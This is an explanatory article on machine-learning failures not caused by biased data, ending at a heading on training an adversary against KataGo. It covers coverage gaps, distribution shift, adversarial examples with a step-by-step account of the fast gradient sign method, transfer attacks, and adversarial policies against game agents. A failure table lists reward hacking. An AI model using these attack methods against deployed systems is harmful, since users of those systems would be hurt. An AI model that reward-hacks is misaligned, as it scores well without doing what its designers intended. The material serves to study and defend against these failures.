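# Machine-learning failures that do not come from biased training data

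## What can go wrong when the training data are not biased?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. These programs read medical scans, recognise faces, translate, play board games and answer questions in ordinary language. People commonly blame their failures on biased data, meaning examples that left some group out, carried wrong labels or recorded somebody's prejudice. That is often the cause, but learned programs also make errors that accurate and representative examples would not have prevented. Some kinds of case are too rare for a program to learn, some weaknesses appear only when an opponent looks for them, and sometimes the training rewards the wrong thing.

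### Models, training and testing

A machine-learning model is a formula that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as the chance that the applicant will repay. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far an output is from the right answer, and training adjusts the parameters until the average loss on the training examples is small. In *The worst of both worlds*, a comparison of research errors in psychology and machine learning, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) distinguish between choosing a family of formulas, choosing a loss function and choosing a procedure for searching the family. A developer can make any of these choices badly even when the data are faultless.

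The dominant family of models today is the neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights and constants are the parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training usually starts from random values and moves each parameter in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

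A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some examples back for testing. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) works through a loan example in which data on 1,000 people are split into 600 examples for training, 100 for comparing candidate models during development and 300 for the final test. The test score estimates how well the model will do only on new cases of the same kind.

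Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game program or a robot, using numerical rewards rather than a list of right answers. The agent takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's behaviour produces the data, so there may be no existing dataset that could be biased, but the reward and the training environment can still be wrong.

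### What counts as biased data

The word "bias" is confusing here because it has several technical meanings. Hoiem, in *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a University of Illinois lecture, lists four: a model too limited to fit the truth, an estimate that stays wrong even with infinite samples, training data that differ from the data the model is used on, and faulty human thinking. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish bias, which distorts a result systematically, from random error, which balances out on average. *Five views on the foundations of data science* suggests that the word has become nearly useless.

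Training data are biased, in the sense used here, when they misrepresent the cases a system will handle, through skewed sampling, wrong labels or recorded prejudice. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers long used to train image classifiers, is an example of skewed sampling. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its pictures came from the United States and 1% from China, although its makers intended it to cover natural images in general.

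As a working test, biased data did not cause an error if the error would remain even with training data that were an accurate, representative sample of the cases met in use.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, describes two invented cases in which the same remedy works for one model but not the other. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague's model rates job candidates and marks women down. It was trained on scores that people gave to past candidates. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the new scores reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. His data fail the working test, and only better labels would help him. Whether her data also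 fail depends on whether women were scarce in her pictures because of how the pictures were gathered or because few women use the product, which the paper doesn't specify.

The working test alone would pass data that accurately record an unjust world. In 2018 women held 5% of chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and stress that it arises even with perfect measurement and sampling. The definition therefore has to include recorded prejudice separately, because the complaint is about what the system should do with an accurate record.

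### Rare cases and changed conditions

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a random sample of 10,000 of its patients, with every record correct, and one patient in a thousand has an unusual form of a disease. The sample will include ten such patients, give or take three. The sample is unbiased, but ten examples may still be too few to learn from, particularly if the unusual form looks like something common.

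Ordinary scores will barely reflect the failure. A model that is wrong about every one of these patients loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test set of another 2,000 patients would include about two of them, and there is a 14% chance (0.999 to the power 2,000) that it would include none. If the unusual form affected one patient in 100,000, there would be about a 90% chance that the training sample contained no examples of it.

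A coverage gap occurs when a kind of case is too rare in the training data for the model to learn, even when the data show it in its true proportion. A larger sample would help, as would collecting data from more patients with an unusual form of a disease. The added data would improve the model for those patients, even though they would make the sample less representative.

Some researchers count coverage gaps as bias. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant, and observe that a model will probably serve the pregnant patients worse even if the sampling is perfect. They call this representation bias. In the 2019 version of their paper, they state formally that it can occur even when the training distribution matches the true one, so that there is no selection bias in the statistician's sense. Hullman and colleagues also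 note that the definition allows this. The dispute is mostly about words. There is a case for the broader usage, since the model can serve these patients worse even when the sampling is fair. The narrower usage has a practical advantage, because someone who hears that the data are biased will look for a fault in how they were collected, and a pure coverage gap doesn't involve one.

Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the training data and the cases met in use, is harder to classify. A model trained on records that describe Boston perfectly may still make errors in Indianapolis, or in Boston thirty years later. Suresh and Guttag count this as representation bias too, and so does a literal reading of the working test, because a sample from Indianapolis would have removed the error. But nobody can sample the future, and the damage also depends on what the model learned. *Failure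 Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which two reinforcement-learning agents learned to reach a goal in a simulated world while avoiding lava. When the researchers moved the lava slightly, the agents no longer avoided it. The training world was accurate, but the agents could succeed in it by learning a particular path instead of learning to avoid lava.

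People are poor at guessing which differences from the training data will matter. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. The network will probably also work on colour pictures, but it cannot label a fish correctly because "fish" was never among its options.

### Where the error comes from

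Statistical theory divides error in another way, by its source in the learning process. Write R(f) for the average loss of a model f over all the cases the world could supply, and Rₙ(f) for its average loss on the n training examples. Developers want a low R, but training has access only to Rₙ. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the theory, use these quantities to separate the following parts:

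- **Irreducible noise** (the Bayes risk) is the lowest average loss that any rule could reach. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can get both right.
- **Approximation error** is the gap between that minimum and the best model in the chosen family. A straight line cannot follow a curve.
- **Statistical error** is the largest gap between R and Rₙ for any model in the family. It exists because the sample is finite.
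- **Optimisation error** is the gap, measured on the training examples, between the model that training returned and the best one it could have returned.

Averaged over possible training samples, they combine into a bound:

R(trained model) ≤ irreducible noise + approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error

The bound follows from comparing the trained model with any rival in the family. The trained model's true risk exceeds its training loss by at most the statistical error. Its training loss exceeds the rival's by at most the optimisation error, and the rival's training loss exceeds the rival's true risk by at most the statistical error. The trained model's true risk therefore exceeds the rival's by at most the optimisation error plus twice the statistical error. Choosing the best model in the family as the rival adds the approximation error to the bound.

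In the older two-part account, a richer family of models lowers approximation error and raises statistical error. These quantities resemble the "bias" and "variance" of statistics textbooks, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that they are not the same. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added approximate optimisation to this account and showed that the computation required changes the trade-off for very large datasets. Modern networks fit the older account poorly. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), some families in practical use are so rich that the trade-off suggests learning should be impossible. It does not prove this, because it relies on an upper bound that is loose for large networks. Jiao and colleagues review newer bounds that limit the size of the weights instead of their number, and these can stay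 informative when a network has more parameters than examples.

Every term in the bound can be large even when the data are perfectly representative. The bound also misses some failures. Because R is an average, it can hide poor performance on some kinds of case. For example, a classifier with ten equally common classes scores 94% if it is right 94% of the time on each, but also if it is perfect on nine and right 40% of the time on the tenth. The bound assumes that the cases in use come from the same source as the training cases, so it may not hold if the source changes or an adversary picks the inputs. It also takes the loss function as given, so a model can reach a very low R and still be useless if the loss measures the wrong thing.

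A model can fail to learn useful information that its training data contain. *Anatomy of a failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers imaged the same slices of prostate tissue in infrared, which carries detailed chemical information, and in ordinary colour after staining. They trained the same type of network on each set to spot tumours, and test accuracy was 83.9% on the stained images and 76.4% on the infrared ones. When they converted the infrared images into artificial stained ones and trained on those, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so the infrared images had contained the information the task needed.

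Oh and colleagues next blurred away all spatial detail and retrained the networks. Accuracy on stained images fell by more than 20 percentage points. On infrared images it changed by less than half a point, so the original infrared networks had gained almost nothing from the shapes in the tissue. They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the easiest pattern that works, which here was the overall chemical signature. The uncertainty ranges for the two accuracy figures overlap slightly, but those for a second measure, how reliably the networks rank tumour tissue above healthy tissue, do not. The study covers one organ and one microscope, but both kinds of image show the same tissue, so skewed sampling is an unlikely explanation.

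### How others have sorted the failures

Siva Kumar and colleagues, at Microsoft and Harvard, sorted failures by whether someone caused them on purpose. They list eleven intentional failures, such as altering an input to change the answer or adding bad examples to the training data, and six unintentional ones, including reward hacking, distribution shift and testing under unrealistic conditions. Seven of the eleven attacks involve no traditional break-in, because the attacker sends the system queries or data as any user might. This division suits security teams, who need to know whether they face an attacker. It is less useful for understanding causes, because it separates deliberately altered inputs from naturally occurring inputs that fool a model, though the same weakness in the model may explain both.

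Suresh and Guttag instead classify sources of harm by the stage of work at which they arise. Their 2021 version lists seven: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. They call all of them "bias" mainly to follow precedent, but the name makes it hard to see how many arise after data collection. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones, and deployment bias from using a model for a purpose its makers did not intend. Learning bias, which was not in the 2019 version, comes from modelling choices that widen performance gaps between different kinds of example.

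In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Sara Hooker (2021) disputed the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. She argued that repairing the data is expensive and requires developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the harm and to have complete labels for those features and their proxies. Changing the model's design may be cheaper.

Some of the evidence comes from pruning, the removal of most of a network's weights to make it smaller. Hooker, Courville and Frome (2019), in *Selective Brain Damage*, found that pruning hardly changed overall test accuracy but harmed performance much more on certain classes and images. The data were the same before and after, so pruning made the difference, but the vulnerable images were often of poor quality or wrongly labelled. Hooker's case is therefore strongest as a claim that a choice about the model can affect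 how much a flaw or a gap in the data matters.

A newer scheme, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), sorts incidents into drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and operations. It files the invented legal citations in *Mata v. Avianca* under safety because nobody had put a check in place, regardless of why the language model produced them. This is a sensible way to decide who should fix a problem but a poor guide to what caused it.

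Any list of failure types needs careful handling. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) began as a study of how twelve language models fail at reasoning. Its categories overlapped on 50.1% of the failures, and swapping the order of two tests changed the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. The ways of going wrong in the table below also overlap, so a single error may belong to several classes.

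| Class of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | A kind of case is too rare in the data to be learned | A model misses a form of disease with ten examples among 10,000 patients |
| Distribution shift | The cases in use differ from those in training | An agent runs into lava after someone moves it slightly |
| Adversarial example | A small change to an input produces a wrong answer | Added noise turns a "normal" X-ray reading into "abnormal" |
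| Adversarial policy | An opponent trained against one particular agent makes it fail by legal moves | A weak player beats a champion game program |
| Underspecification | Training can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use | Two equally accurate scan readers disagree on images from a new scanner |
| Hallucination | A language model produces a plausible false statement | A legal brief cites court cases that never took place |
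| Reward hacking | A system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted | A racing agent circles to collect points and never finishes |
| Leakage | Information that real use would not supply inflates the measured accuracy | Scans of one patient appear in both the training set and the test set |

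## Why can a tiny change to an input overturn a model's answer?

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that they could make a neural network classify a yellow school bus as an ostrich by changing the picture in ways a person would not notice, according to *Malevolent Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Random changes of the same size usually do little harm.

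Let x be an input, such as a list of pixel values, let y be its correct label and let L(x, y) be the model's loss. An attacker adds a change δ, whose size may not exceed a budget ε, and looks for the change that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The result is an adversarial example if the model gives a wrong answer although a person would still give the label y. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. Under the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the squared changes across all pixels may add up to at most ε². An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

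A test score doesn't measure this weakness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust error as the probability that a randomly drawn input can be changed, within a set limit, so that the model gets it wrong. A model can have a low test error and a very high robust error, because the altered inputs almost never turn up in ordinary data.

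### How small changes add up

Finding the worst possible change to a deep network's input is usually too hard, so attackers approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to do this, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Feed x to the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each pixel. These rates form the gradient. Training uses the same calculation, but for the weights.
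3. Keep only the sign of each rate.
4. Add ε to every pixel with a positive sign and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative one.

The attacker adds δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) to the input x, where L is the loss, y is the label and ε is the most any pixel may change. Near x, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times the gradient for that pixel. The maximum norm limits each pixel separately, so the attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full ε, even pixels that barely affect the loss.

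The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs and the average size of a weight is 0.1. Raising each input by 0.01 if its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 if its weight is negative, adds an average of 0.001 per input, so the score rises by 10. With 100 inputs, the same change raises the score by only 0.1. In general, the score rises by εmn, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs.

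Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and the signs of the changes are random, the larger model's score typically moves by about 0.1 instead of 10. Whether a movement of 10 matters depends on how much scores normally vary. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the larger model's scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the attack will overturn nearly every answer. The smaller model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a movement of 0.1 will overturn far fewer.

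Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the attacked digits wrong. A neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. The changes to the digits were not tiny, since ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people could still read the digits easily. For a photograph from ImageNet, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed a network's answer.

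"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concludes that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A highly nonlinear model, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern, still misclassified 55.4% of the images of digits altered to fool it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

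*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption behind this explanation. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and behave linearly within each one. An input and its attacked version turned out to lie in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than paths in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, which requires both to lie in the same region, but small effects can still add up across many regions if the slopes are similar. Goodfellow and colleagues' plots show scores changing in long straight segments as the perturbation size ε grows. A bigger gap in the linear account is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

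### Faint patterns that predict the answer

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the explanation in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful when the average of y · f(x + δ) stays positive even if an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but fails under attack. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both reduce the loss.

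Suppose pictures of cats and dogs differ in two independent, normally distributed patterns. A bold pattern averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right answer 84% of the time. A faint pattern averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. The most accurate rule adds 40 times the faint pattern to the bold one and answers "cat" if the total is positive. It is right almost 99% of the time, and a typical cat scores 5. Lowering the faint pattern by 0.2 reduces that cat's score to −3, which changes the answer to "dog". If a rule used only the bold pattern, lowering that pattern by 0.2 would reduce its accuracy on cats only from 84% to 79%.

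Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such patterns. For each training picture, they chose a target class and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class. They then labelled the picture with the target class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained fresh networks on this set and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

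| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, each class always given the same target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row gives the strongest evidence. If every attacked dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from something in the tiny changes that also predicts the class of ordinary pictures. The random version is slightly weaker evidence because, as Gabriel Goh showed, a little information from robust features leaks into it.

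They also used a network that had already learned to withstand attacks to rebuild each training picture, keeping mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced networks with good accuracy both with and without attacks. When they rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network instead, the new networks had good accuracy without attacks but almost no resistance to them. Changing the training data was therefore enough to change how vulnerable the networks were.

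This does not mean the original data were biased. The faint, fragile patterns also predict the labels in the held-out test set, so a larger sample collected in the same way would contain them too. Oscar Deniz of the University of Castilla-La Mancha told Communications of the ACM that the problem lies in current forms of machine learning and not in the data. His view is compatible with the patterns being in the data, because the training objective does not penalize a model for relying on them.

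The account doesn't cover every attack. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so a change that looks like noise may still be related to something a person would recognise.

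### Why robustness can take more data

Even when robust patterns exist, a model may need many more examples to learn them well enough. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple problem in which each of an input's d coordinates is a class average of typical size 1 plus random noise. Even if the noise is larger than the class average, up to a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example can be enough to train a linear model with an ordinary error of at most 1%.

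A model can classify new inputs after seeing one example by using that example as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but on a new input with d coordinates the noise mostly cancels, while the class signal adds up to about d. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by changing each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This moves the score by about ε × d × d^(1/4), which exceeds the signal once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the model needs roughly ε²√d examples to withstand the attack. For a fixed ε, that number grows as √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000.

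Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning algorithm needs nearly this much training data. However, the extra amount depends on the kind of data. When pixels are nearly black or white, as in MNIST, rounding each one to black or white can remove most of the need for extra data.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 fits the theory. After adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, the network classified the training pictures almost perfectly even under attack. On the test pictures, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% of the time under attack. An unbiased dataset can therefore be large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness. The theorem doesn't describe what happens inside a network when an attack succeeds, which the next explanation addresses.

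### Features that share space

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, often describe a layer's activity as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction in the space of possible activity, and its activation measures how strongly it is present. A layer with 512 numbers can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

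Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ for its activation. The layer's activity is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and reading off feature j gives:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over all i other than j

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum stays small, and the network can learn to ignore small values. Suppose feature j overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If two of them are fully active, with activations of 1, they add 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who raises all 50 activations by 0.2 adds 1.0, which makes feature j look fully present.

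*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested a 2022 proposal by Elhage and colleagues that models are vulnerable to tiny input changes because of superposition, which means storing more features than there are hidden units. Gorton and Lewis built toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. A model can store more features without much everyday interference when each feature is usually zero, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features were active. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where features lay in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and the ordinary models had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

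Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet18s, image networks of a standard design, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Because nobody can directly count the features in a real network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition, although activity might be easier to rebuild for other reasons. A strong attack that takes many gradient steps raised the average number of active features in the final layer they studied from 126 to 351, while the one-step gradient-sign attack raised it only to 128.

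In the toy models, more superposition causes more vulnerability. The most important causal question is whether the same is true in real networks, but the experiments could not test this because no method exists for changing superposition in a real network while leaving everything else alone. In the ResNet18s, the experiments showed only that training for robustness changes a stand-in measure of superposition.

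A follow-up by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first appeared in October 2025 and partly fills this gap. They placed a narrow layer just before the output, so that the network had to represent its classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. In small artificial tasks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between classes. Attacks found by following the gradient pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

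Stevinson and colleagues repeated the work with vision transformers, a modern type of image network. When CIFAR-10's ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Compression to two dimensions also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 59%, though a different network design showed the same trend in overlap with a smaller loss of accuracy. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

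Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) connects superposition with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave the same kind of toy model 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 faint features at every setting tried, including two where an ordinary model kept all 100. With fewer features to store, the model needed less superposition. The result is limited because the strong features were 30 times larger than the faint ones and the task was to reconstruct the input, so errors on the faint features added very little to the total error. Real fragile features may be useful for classification, and dropping them may hurt performance more.

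### Are networks too tidy for this explanation?

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts together. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's wide hidden layers, and its positive and negative activity count as separate poles. A companion paper co-written by Lewis of the superposition study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in another model have a single dominant role, though some mix unrelated ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

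These findings mostly concern a different part of the network. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, while the neurons are in separate, wider layers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions, but not in the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues measured overlaps between the directions for different classes at the output. A ResNet18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so those directions can't all be at right angles to each other, even if its neurons aren't compressed.

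Weak neuron activity matters little on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the layers they studied and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But an attacker can choose an input that lines up many weak effects so that they no longer cancel. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also questions how much can be concluded without considering which inputs a model receives. Larger models may have more activity to exploit. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them.

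Cammarata's argument casts doubt on the stronger claim that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. He argues that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an image network that supplied some of the best-known evidence for superposition. He reports that ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer easy to interpret, and that smaller versions learned broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis. Attacking the improved networks would help test the claim about adversarial examples. If they were as easy to fool as the old ones, neurons that mix unrelated concepts could not be the main cause. The evidence so far supports superposition as one mechanism that can make a network vulnerable, but how much it contributes in real networks is unknown.

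### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even if the other has a different design or was trained on different examples. Attackers can therefore build an attack on a model of their own and use it against one whose weights they can't see. Averaging the predictions of several models gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, an attack designed against one of them still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%.

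"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" found that different models tend to make the same mistake. When a neural network and a simple linear model both misclassified a deliberately altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The paper's explanation is that both models learn similar weights from similar data, so a change that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with the other's.

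Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by fragile features that different networks share. They trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, which they had made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. Attacks made against ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Nakkiran's special adversarial examples fit the same pattern, since they don't transfer and another network trained on them learns nothing useful.

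Stevinson and colleagues varied how similarly their small models arranged their features by changing the correlations between inputs. When the inputs were uncorrelated, models with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlation, which forced nearly the same arrangement on every model, raised it to 98%. Attacks can transfer between models with different weights because rotating all the feature directions together leaves every overlap vᵢ · vⱼ unchanged, so the best attack on the input stays the same.

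## How can a superhuman game program lose to a weak opponent?

Adversarial examples also work against agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that played four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. The agents chose each action based on the last four screen images. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method, which needs a correct answer to push the agent away from. A video game doesn't supply one for each frame, so they used the agent's own preferred action, assuming that a well-trained agent usually chooses well.

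In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut an agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is stored in ordinary 8-bit form. Another version of the attack changed a few pixels a lot, and in Pong it drew a fake ball below the real one. All three training methods in the study produced vulnerable agents. Attacks built on one agent also worked against agents trained separately, though less effectively.

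As with pictures, the direction of the change matters more than its size. Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), found that changes computed from the gradient were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise. An attacker could also save effort by altering only some frames, using the agent's estimate of how well it will do to choose them.

### Robots that win by falling over

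These attackers edit the agent's input directly, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving, and a trader can change a rival program's market data only by placing orders. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested whether an attacker limited to ordinary actions could still make an agent fail by training adversarial policies, each against one particular opponent.

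The test games used simulated robots. In one, a runner has to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In others, a kicker faces a goalkeeper or two robots wrestle. Another team had already trained the victims by self-play, in which an agent produces its own data by playing against itself. The victims had practised against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

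Gleave and colleagues kept each victim fixed while training an adversary against it. A fixed opponent is effectively part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a way to beat it. The adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It had no access to the victim's weights. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had.

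In the running game, the adversary learned to collapse on the ground in a contorted position. It never stood up, but the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, showing it a typical starting position instead. The runner then won 99% of games against the same adversary. Against the normal blocker, the runner did worse with this change, and the blocker won 78% of games instead of 47%. Seeing the opponent therefore helped the runner in normal games, but the adversary exploited it.

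The adversary had found particular positions that disrupted the victim, much as a gradient attack finds a particular pattern of noise. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough in running and wrestling, where a motionless robot and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, though they won up to half in the penalty game.

The attack was weaker in wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses immediately. There the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary beat the other two victims in only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controlled fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 joint measurements instead of 24. That fits with adversarial examples, where small effects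 add up across inputs, but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

### Average results and worst cases

A game is transitive if its players can be ranked so that higher-ranked players beat lower-ranked ones. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Running and wrestling games can also be non-transitive, even though professionals reliably beat amateurs at both. The collapsing robot beat a runner that could see it but lost to the same runner with its view blocked, although the runner did better in normal games when it could see its opponent.

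Average results against a group of opponents can therefore conceal a serious weakness. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe a measure of the worst case. Write u(σ, π) for the average result of strategy σ against strategy π, and v for the result when both sides play perfectly. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

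The strategy σ that reaches the maximum is the best response to π. If one side has an advantage, such as moving first, the measure averages over both sides.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the value of the game, v, is 0. The best response is always to play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. A program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, yet it breaks even on average against opponents who choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Only a program that chooses that way has an exploitability of 0.

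Researchers have computed exploitability exactly for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, too many for an exact computation. But any adversary's results against a program give a lower bound on its exploitability, because the best response must do at least as well.

There were reasons to expect a strong self-trained Go program to have few such weaknesses. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical versions can cycle through strategies without converging if the game is non-transitive, but some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. Self-play should also find and remove any weakness that is easy to discover.

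### Training an adversary against KataGo

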